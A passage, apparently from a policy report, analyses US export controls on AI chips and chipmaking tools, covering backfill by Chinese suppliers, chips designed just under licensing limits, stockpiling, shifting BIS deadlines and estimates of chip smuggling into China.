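| Naura (China) | 2.2 | 4.1 | about 90% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | 3.1 | 11.0 | about 250% |

American toolmakers sold more to China after the controls than before. Chinese companies were building many factories for older types of chips, which the rules mostly did not restrict, and were buying equipment in anticipation of further restrictions. The House Select Committee on China calculated that the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

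ASML's sales jumped largely because it delivered machines that Chinese customers had ordered earlier. People often mistake this for backfill, but ASML makes lithography machines, which Applied and Lam do not, so a Chinese factory that could not buy an etching machine from Lam could not get one from ASML.

Applied and Lam's direct rivals are Tokyo Electron, Naura and several smaller firms. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion to about $50 billion over the period, according to the industry association SEMI, or by roughly half excluding ASML's sales. If Applied and Lam had kept up with the rest of the market, they would have sold China about $3 billion more in 2024. Their rivals presumably took most of that, since Chinese factories could buy similar machines elsewhere. But Naura would have gained some of those sales even without controls, because China subsidises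 factories and presses them to buy Chinese tools.

Chinese toolmakers have since grown more ambitious. Huawei launched a tool company, SiCarrier, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Global Times reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics showed a model of a new lithography machine in late 2026, and that the company's machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. These are "dry" machines, an older type than the immersion machines SMIC needs for AI chips. Where the allies' rules block only ASML's machines, China has no equivalent to buy, and Epoch AI does not expect one until after 2030.

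When a control binds only American toolmakers, they lobby to extend it to their foreign rivals. The Match Act in the pending defence bill would restrict those rivals too, so Japanese and Dutch firms would take fewer of the sales that American firms give up, and Naura would gain more.

Allied governments may resent having American rules applied to their companies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of direction already make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. A government that expects Washington to relent has reason to let its own toolmakers keep selling in the meantime.

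### Studies of suppliers and of Chinese innovation

The most useful study of what happens to compliant suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva. It uses records of which companies supply which others to follow American firms whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls, and compares them with similar suppliers whose customers did not.

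The affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

Careful firms gave up sales that the law still allowed, which left more for rivals to pick up. But the $130 billion is lost market value, not lost sales, and it reflects what investors expected. The study also covers many kinds of suppliers in the period before the AI boom, when a refused order was harder to replace, so its findings fit a small supplier today better than they fit Nvidia.

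Companies that lose sales do not necessarily cut research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), by Andreas Schumacher for CSIS, found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Thirty firms is a small sample, and cuts in research take years to show up in products. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that refusing Chinese orders quickly weakens American chip companies.

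Patents offer a larger sample. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in technology fields covered by US restrictions with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions began. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affect all fields alike. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, while applications there by Chinese firms and firms from other countries did not fall significantly.

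The restrictions also seem to have reduced Chinese firms' patent applications abroad. The study suggests that companies selling mainly to the United States lost part of their market and so had less reason to innovate. This conflicts with the idea that controls only spur Chinese firms to innovate. However, patent applications are a poor measure of a firm's sales, and companies may stop filing in a country for legal or political reasons while continuing to invent.

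*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) estimates how much Chinese invention relies on American science by using language-processing software to match the scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the papers they probably came from. Earlier research used only the 1% or so of Chinese patents whose citations could be checked. The study concludes that cutting China off from American science may not hold back its innovation. This weakens the case for controls on knowledge but has little bearing on controls on machines. Huawei's engineers understand high-bandwidth memory well enough but lack factories that can make it in quantity.

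*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often software developers copied AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy dates, including the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. It compares these counts with those for other kinds of project. The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. For example, ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and interest in AI projects would have risen sharply without any controls. The study also infers developers' locations from the hours they work, which cannot distinguish China from Singapore or Taiwan.

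None of these studies measures backfill directly. Together they make it likely that compliant suppliers lost real business because of the controls, but they don't show how much of it went to Chinese rivals.

### The legal risk of buying Huawei's chips

BIS can also try to stop backfill by targeting buyers, as it did in May 2025 when it warned about Huawei's Ascend chips. The guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that Huawei had probably designed or made in breach of US rules. A long-standing rule forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance or use an item knowing that it is the product of a violation, and the guidance made it much harder for buyers of these chips to claim not to know this. BIS's announcement at first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US rules, but BIS soon removed that phrase.

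The guidance matters little to a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips anyway. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered Ascend chips since it was issued. China's commerce ministry also warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, which gives firms in China a stronger reason to ignore it than to follow it.

A buyer elsewhere has more to lose. Suppose a Malaysian operator could save $30 million by buying 3,000 Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. It expects to earn $100 million over several years from new Nvidia machines, but BIS could respond to the Huawei purchase by cutting off its access to them. The operator should buy from Huawei only if it thinks the chance of losing that access is below 30%. The November 2026 rule strengthens the threat because BIS can now refuse the operator a licence without proving anything about its Ascend chips.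 But if BIS takes months to process its applications, the operator has less to lose and Huawei's offer looks better.

Sales outside China have been very small, which is what BIS wanted. Days after the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence that any Chinese company was running a large cluster of AI chips in its own data centre abroad.

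The guidance probably explains little of this. Huawei cannot make enough chips for customers in China, where buyers accept its software and the government wants them to buy its chips, so it would have had few to export anyway. The effect of the guidance can be properly tested only when Huawei has chips to spare, and by then the models named in the guidance will be out of date. BIS would have to make the same case against the Ascend 950, which depends more on SMIC's factories and less on dies from TSMC.

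### Evidence that would settle the question

The H200s in Hong Kong could provide the best test of whether denying China American chips gives Huawei more sales. If Beijing let all 600,000 into the mainland, Chinese companies would have lawful American chips with more than half the computing power of Huawei's whole output for the year. If Ascend prices then fell and Huawei's customers cancelled orders, that would show that American chips take business from Huawei and that denying them to China returns it. If neither happened, that would show that denying them gives Huawei little business.

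Data on factories would help estimate backfill more than data on market shares. The estimate depends on how many wafers SMIC makes for AI chips, how many working chips those wafers yield, and how much high-bandwidth memory CXMT supplies. If output rises only as fast as new machines and memory arrive, those supplies limit it, not demand from buyers whom compliant producers turned away. If SMIC or CXMT decided to build a factory after a particular American control, and its lenders cited the lost Nvidia supply, that would be evidence of slower backfill that annual sales don't show.

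IDC or another market research firm could also break down Nvidia's figures by model and identify which chips came through lawful channels. The current totals combine H20 sales with smuggled B300 sales, although a fall in the first and a rise in the second have opposite implications.

For chipmaking tools, researchers would need data on orders by machine type and factory. If the Match Act or a similar agreement restricted Japanese etching machines on a known date, researchers could compare Chinese factories' purchases of those machines with their purchases of unrestricted types. If Naura's sales jumped only for the restricted types, the increase would show how much of the demand Tokyo Electron had been meeting and how much of it China can now meet itself.

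## What staged, delayed and reversed measures did to behaviour

BIS has introduced most of its AI chip rules in stages, with notice periods, provisional permissions and limits that rise on set dates. It has since moved several of the dates and dropped some of the rules. Governments phase measures in to give producers time to adapt, but notice also lets buyers stock up and designers develop products that fall just outside the limit. It gives everyone else a reason to wait and see whether the rule will last.

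### Chips built to fit the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both the TPP limit of 4,800 and the limit on link speed. Within about a month, Nvidia was selling the A800, which had slower links. The H800 followed in March 2023, and its TPP was more than three times the limit.

After BIS replaced the link test in October 2023, Nvidia prepared three new chips for China within weeks. These figures follow from the chips' peak speeds and die sizes:

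| Chip | Date | TPP | Performance density | The limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | 4,992 | Not yet a test | Link speed of 600 (it had 400) |
| H800 | March 2023 | About 15,800 | Not yet a test | Link speed of 600 (it had 400) |
| H20 | November 2023 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | November 2023 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | November 2023 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

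All three of the later chips were within 4% of a limit. BIS had tried to prevent this in its 2023 rule. Mondaq describes a "gray zone" of chips that were below the main limit but still went against the rule's purpose, and exporters had to report these to BIS before shipping them. Nvidia designed its chips to fall below that zone too.

The new limits still forced a cut in processing power. The H800 had all of the H100's TPP, while the H20 had about 15% of it. But BIS had not limited memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory about a fifth faster than the H100 could. This combination made the H20 weak for training models but good for running them.

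Nvidia could respond so quickly because it made these chips by disabling some of the capability of silicon it already produced. A producer that doubts a rule will last has reason to delay an expensive redesign, but little reason to delay a cheap one. Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024 at roughly $12,000 each, which brought in about $12 billion.

BIS was slower. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* noted in 2023 that the agency expected to update its limits at least once a year. A designer could therefore expect many months of sales from each new chip; the A800 lasted 11 months and the H800 seven. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day", but the H20 stayed legal for another 16 months.

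A short gap in export controls can still matter more than a year after it closes. DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that BIS had restricted 14 months before the release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule gives companies less reason to design chips up to the limit, because chips designed for China after the rule can't get case-by-case review. Chips below the older limits usually still need no licence, and Chinese companies' orders for millions of Nvidia workstation cards suggest that demand still shifts to products just outside the controls.

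### Stocking up before a control

Chinese buyers had months of warning before the December 2024 controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. Newspapers were reporting the plans by July. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that American controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors until then. BIS published the rule on 2 December and gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the memory controls.

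Chinese buyers stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before it was controlled. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and smaller Chinese firms had been buying extra memory from Samsung since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips, which take eight stacks each.

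Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips in 2025 by one count, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of memory stacks to run out in 2026. The memory control would therefore have taken about two years to affect production at the company it mattered to most. Storing the stacks during a memory shortage probably cost Huawei little.

Chipmaking tools show a less tidy pattern. These are the shares of two toolmakers' sales that went to China in each quarter of 2024, from their quarterly results (ASML's are shares of machine sales only):

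| Toolmaker | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 49% | 49% | 47% | 27% |
| Lam Research | 42% | 39% | 37% | 31% |

Chinese customs recorded almost $26 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in the first seven months of the year, a record for the period. Sales were highest early in the year and then fell, whereas they should have peaked just before the December rule if buyers had been reacting only to it. Some of the buying was surely precautionary, but that share can't be worked out from the totals, because ASML's backlog and China's new factories for older chips also raised them.

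Stockpiled chipmaking tools weaken an export control for longer than stockpiled memory does. Huawei uses up memory stacks as it makes chips, but a factory can run an etching machine for a decade or more if it can get spare parts.

When a control came without warning, the seller bore the cost. Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the chip. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It first estimated its losses on stock and purchase commitments at $5.5 billion, then booked $4.5 billion. Nvidia had slowed the chips to meet American export limits, so buyers elsewhere had little use for them.

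BIS has also shortened a notice period after announcing it. On 17 October 2023 it announced limits that were due to apply from 17 November. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips applied at once, which gave buyers six days instead of 31 to take delivery. By that August, according to the Financial Times, Chinese internet companies had ordered $1 billion of A800s for delivery in 2023 and $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

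### How a foundry decides what a chip is

Foundries have to decide, before a chip is finished, whether it needs a licence. From 2023, BIS told them to be suspicious of any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why a threshold of 50 billion transistors had not been enough. Some controlled chips have fewer. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and pay another firm to build it into a larger package. Contracts could stop the foundry from studying the customer's design file, and a design file doesn't always reveal how fast a chip will be.

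BIS therefore turned to facts that a foundry or packager can check. Since 31 January 2025, it has presumed that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is controlled. An approved or authorized designer can overcome this presumption by stating what the chip is. Otherwise, a packager on BIS's approved list can overcome it by confirming that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can do the same if it packages the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

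BIS estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of its silicon by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. A 16-nanometre process fits about 30 million, so reaching the 30 billion limit would take 1,000 square millimetres, but lithography machines cannot print a single die larger than about 860. A 5-nanometre process fits roughly 140 million, so a die of about 215 square millimetres reaches the limit. The method overestimates the count. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors but would be counted as having more than 110 billion.

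For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises on a published schedule to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS does not mention 2028 in its explanation, but the 35 billion limit presumably continues that year. Ordinary chips gain transistors every year. Apple's M4, used in tablets and laptops, already has 28 billion, so a fixed limit would soon catch similar chips from designers without approval.

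This phasing lets designers know years ahead what they can build. BIS gives up little, because the higher limits exclude the memory that most powerful AI chips need.

### Provisional status and a moving deadline

BIS put 33 designers on its first approved list without asking them to apply. Most were large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but a few were foreign, such as Infineon and MediaTek. Smaller designers with headquarters in Taiwan, or in two country groups made up mostly of US allies, could get provisional "authorized" status if they gave their foundry information about themselves. The foundry had to report this information to BIS every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the chips it had made for them.

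After 13 April 2026, designers were to keep provisional status only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days from the application. On 7 April, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the date to 31 December, saying that designers needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers.

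The 180-day limit on provisional status may disadvantage designers that apply early. Under the 2025 wording, a designer that applied on 1 September 2026 would lose the status on 28 February 2027 if BIS had not yet decided, while one that applied on 31 December would keep it until 29 June. BIS's summary of the April 2026 rule suggests instead that all applicants get 180 days from the deadline, in which case applying early would not change when the status expires.

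Designers therefore have a strong incentive to apply in December, and BIS will then have to decide all the applications in the same six months. Designers whose applications it does not decide in time will lose their provisional status because of its delay. BIS could avoid this by letting provisional status last until it decides, provided the designer applied before the deadline.

Approval is still worth having early for one reason. The foundry no longer has to report on a designer once BIS approves it.

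### Three days' notice in November 2026

The November 2026 rule changed which of these routes a designer can use. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

| Where the designer is based | How a foundry could clear its chips from January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On BIS's approved list, in any country | The designer's statement | The same |
| Taiwan and allied countries | The designer's statement, with quarterly reports | The same, until provisional status ends |
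| The five newly controlled countries, and others that BIS watches on security or missile grounds | A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager | Approval in most cases, or a licence |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries | A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager | A licence, because these designers cannot win approval |

National Law Review advises foundries to check the location of both a chip designer and its ultimate parent's headquarters, because either can make the old route unavailable.

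The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change would give the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The change also covered many chips that have nothing to do with AI. For example, TSMC can no longer clear a Chinese company's 16-nanometre television chip by its transistor count, even if the chip has a tenth of the permitted number.

TSMC stopped work on some orders within a day of the rule taking effect, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Without licences, Chinese designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held back chips for designers outside China while it checked them.

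*TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a source who expected the rule to "hit many emerging startups in many Asian nations". TSMC has not confirmed the wider pause in shipments, and nobody has said how many it covers.

An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so some designers had paid in September for wafers that TSMC could not deliver in November. Goods already in transit when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive, according to WilmerHale, but this did not help chips still in the factory.

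Israeli designers, by contrast, cannot have provisional status. This seems to have had little effect on them for most of 2025 and 2026, because the worldwide licence requirement behind the foundry checks came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule has its own worldwide licence requirement for any chip over the data-centre limits whose designer is neither approved nor authorized.

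Israeli companies could apply for approval starting in January 2025. A company that applied when it seemed unnecessary would now be better off than a competitor that waited.

### The rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country into one of three tiers. Companies in 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and companies in embargoed countries such as China could buy hardly any. The middle tier held every other country, including Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions*.

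Each middle-tier country had a quota for 2025 to 2027. A data-centre company there could obtain chips outside the quota by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to meet security and reporting conditions and let the US government examine its business. Companies from allied countries could apply for a broader version that covered data centres in several countries.

Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from 15 January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

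Middle-tier firms had reasons to act during the four months' notice. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas advised data centres to apply for validated status if they wanted large numbers of chips. They warned that this would mean, among other things, disclosing trade secrets to the US government and perhaps giving up business with China. They also expected companies to apply for licences before their deals were final, to secure a share of the quota before it ran out. Under a quota, firms benefit from applying early, whether or not they are ready to use the chips.

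BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, two days before compliance with most of its requirements was due (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*).

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving doubt about whether the older controls still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS settled this only in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). By then, a firm that took non-enforcement to mean there was no rule had been at risk of breaking the law for a year.

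Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft replacement from early 2026 that would have quickly approved orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subjected larger buyers to inspections, and required the largest to invest in the United States. The government withdrew it within weeks and did not say why.

In January 2025, a data-centre company in Malaysia had reason to prepare for a quota. In May it had reason to expect no new rule, and in February 2026 to prepare for inspections. In November 2026 it became subject to a licence requirement and a limit on its Chinese customers, which gave existing services 90 days to comply. Until then, waiting would have served it well.

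### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. BIS put the rule into force at the end of September 2025 without advance notice. Six weeks later, BIS suspended it for a year under a truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports.

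The notice suspending the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), would have restored every provision automatically on 10 November 2026. On 5 November, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in line with an extension of the truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). As of early December 2026 the rule is still suspended, and it will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

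Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) advised firms to use the one-year suspension to check who owned each customer, and to watch for another postponement. At least some firms seem to have stopped preparing. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026), written in late October, urged companies that had paused or shelved the work to move quickly, but the deadline was gone two weeks later.

Whether it makes sense to prepare depends on what it costs to be caught out. Preparing pays when:

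chance that the deadline holds × cost of being unready > cost of preparing

Suppose checking every customer's ownership before the deadline costs an exporter $300,000, and rushing the checks after the rule returns, with some shipments on hold, would cost $500,000. The exporter should check early only if it thinks the deadline has more than a 60% chance of holding. An exporter that has just seen BIS extend the deadline with only four days left may well think the chance is lower.

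A chip designer deciding whether to apply for approval has a much easier choice. If an application costs $50,000 and losing access to TSMC would cost $20 million, applying is worthwhile even if the deadline has only a 1% chance of holding. Moving a deadline therefore does the most harm where preparation is expensive and the penalty for being late is mild.

The year's suspension also helped the companies the rule targeted. A subsidiary 60% owned by a listed firm could keep buying, subject to the other controls, and knew when it had to finish. Its parent had time to sell enough shares to cut its stake to 49%. Nobody has published figures on how many firms did either. BIS expected the suspension to mean 245 fewer licence applications over the year, but that estimate doesn't count exporters who would have given up the sales without applying.

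It is unclear whether the pause lifted the duty to look into a customer's ownership when there are signs of a listed owner. Crowell & Moring say exporters must still do this, but Dechert describes the duty as part of the affiliates rule, and the Federal Register notice says BIS was suspending all the changes that rule had made. A careful exporter will pay for the checks anyway, while its competitor has an argument for skipping them.

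### Who lost by preparing early

Firms lost most when they prepared for one particular permission. A Polish or Emirati data-centre company that applied for validated status in early 2025 wasted its effort, because BIS dropped the status in May and deleted it the next year. If the company had turned away Chinese customers to improve its chances, it also lost their rent.

Lin and Harithas advised Chinese chip designers to move their packaging to approved firms outside China, which could then vouch for their chips. That worked for less than two years. A designer in Malaysia or Singapore that relied on the published schedule and planned a 33-billion-transistor chip for 2027 can no longer use the higher limit without BIS approval.

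Any exporter that dropped half-owned subsidiaries of listed firms in October 2025 will have given up about 14 months of lawful sales by January 2027. The New York Fed found that American suppliers dropped even Chinese customers the controls did not cover, which suggests that some exporters dropped these subsidiaries too.

Preparation that suited several rules stayed useful longer. Records of who owns each customer would have helped with validated status in 2025 and will help if the affiliates rule returns. The November 2026 rule requires them. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that supplying chips to cloud firms that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag, as Mondaq reported at the time. A cloud firm that began keeping good records at that point had an 18-month head start on the November 2026 rule.

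Firms can't always know which preparations will stay useful, and nobody has published what they spent on the ones that didn't. Those losses may be small compared with the $4.5 billion that Nvidia lost on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the rules, but they fell almost entirely on producers and operators that meant to comply. Huawei gained from preparing early because the ban it had prepared for took effect.

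### Which kinds of phasing the cases favour

Controls on goods that buyers can store or use for years work better with short notice. Huawei had about five months' public warning of the memory controls and stockpiled about two years' supply, while the sudden H20 restriction left most of that spring's orders unfilled. But short notice may leave a compliant producer with stock it can't sell. A government that wants producers to follow its limits closely could compensate them, or license the stock they have already made.

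Governments often can't introduce controls by surprise, though. The December 2024 rule took months partly because Washington was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, and officials in several capitals knew what was coming. Sudden rules also contain more mistakes, because producers can point them out only after the rules are issued. BIS is taking comments on the November 2026 rule while TSMC is already applying it.

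Notice does less harm when it is shorter than the time it takes to make the product. If an advanced chip takes three months to make, 60 days' notice would have let TSMC's customers collect chips already well into production, but any new orders would have been finished too late. BIS could have limited the notice period to chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, which would have spared the makers of phone and car chips at little risk.

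Fixed dates work best for applications, records and security features, which buyers cannot hoard, but BIS has to keep them. It set fixed dates for the designer deadline and the return of the affiliates rule, then moved each in the final week. A later date that BIS keeps would do more to make firms prepare than an early one that it moves.

Measures that at first covered only some products have the worst record. The 2022 rule covered fast chips with fast links, so Nvidia sold fast chips with slower links. American rules covered processors 26 months before they covered the memory those processors need, which gave Huawei reason to expect the memory controls and time to prepare for them. Provisional status for designers in allied countries is a better kind of partial coverage because it exempts firms that are unlikely to cheat and gives BIS information about them in the meantime.

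BIS could soon help test these conclusions by publishing how many designers had applied by 13 April 2026, how many had applied by November, and how many applied in the last weeks of December. If most applied at the end, the extension mainly rewarded waiting. If many applied in spring and BIS had not processed their applications, the agency needed the time more than the designers did. BIS could also publish how many designers lost provisional status before it reached a decision.

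The suspension of the affiliates rule ends on 10 January. If BIS extends it again, firms that have not checked who owns their customers will, for the second time, have been right to wait. If the rule returns, licence applications in the following weeks will show how many exporters were ready, and share registers in China and Hong Kong will show how many listed companies had cut their stakes to just under 50%.

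The best evidence on stockpiling would be monthly records of Samsung's memory shipments to China from July 2024 to January 2025. A jump in December would mean that the four weeks between publication and compliance led to more stockpiling, whereas a steady flow since the summer would mean that Huawei had acted on the news reports and a shorter compliance period would have changed little.

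## Whether enforcement makes evasion unprofitable

Chinese companies that had not stocked up before a control took effect could still buy from smugglers, who probably brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China by the end of 2025. Smugglers risked fines of twice the value of the goods and up to 20 years in prison, yet the trade grew. These penalties deter shell companies much less than they deter listed manufacturers, and cases since 2025 make it possible to estimate the difference.

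### How many chips got through

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from what they can see. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that left lawful supply chains and may have gone to China. These total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two allegations account for 89% of that computing power, one about servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

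Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and used a median of about 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives more than 1.1 million, but Epoch AI also discounted the allegations, because courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. Its median estimate from this method was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate was 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave the headline figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

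The dealer method comes from CNAS (2025), whose researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS thought the data were probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate for 2024 to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit as Epoch AI, a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's.

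| Median estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, in chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1 million |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, in H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, in chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI, in H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

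The yearly medians don't add up to the totals because each comes from a separate set of simulations. "Over 450,000 chips" for the two years could refer to either ChinaTalk's 452,000, which measures computing power, or Epoch AI's 466,000, which counts chips.

The estimates agree partly because they share the CNAS dealer model and many of the same press reports. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 128,000 H100s at $25,000 each. But customs offices often disagree about goods that pass through a third port, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

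The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia hardware that draws more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into as many as 1.5 million B200s, which would have about five times the computing power of Epoch AI's median estimate. SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, so it probably includes chips smuggled this year. The firm did not explain how it converted chips to gigawatts, and if the figure covers whole servers and their cooling, the number of chips would be smaller.

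Nvidia, citing recent court cases, puts diversion at less than half of 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Court cases are a poor guide to the total because they leave out diversion the authorities missed.

### Allegations, charges and findings

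The cases differ a great deal in how much anyone has proved:

| Case | Sum or quantity | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, chip-design software | About $45 million of sales | Guilty plea, July 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips | Plea deal |
| Applied Materials, chipmaking tools | About $126 million of shipments | Settlement with BIS, February 2026 |
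| Three people linked to Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers | Charged in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Indicted in August 2026 |
| Greg Lui | $300 million of servers | Arrested and charged in autumn 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation |

The largest prosecution began on 19 March 2026, when federal agents arrested Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw (Fortune, 2026). According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and two others arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they have specified is $510 million, for shipments over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Reports nonetheless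 often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, who was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, are still presumed innocent. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men and says the case has not affected its business.

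Cadence and Applied Materials were penalized for ordinary commercial sales to Chinese buyers on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime, and its $213 million in penalties came to about $140 million after the authorities credited some payments against others. Applied Materials settled a civil case that no court had tested, agreeing to pay BIS $252 million over machines it had sent to the Chinese foundry SMIC, mostly in 2021 and 2022. That was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum.

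### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Asia. Epoch AI quotes a report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia accounted for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as missing, but they were not necessarily smuggled, and its model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

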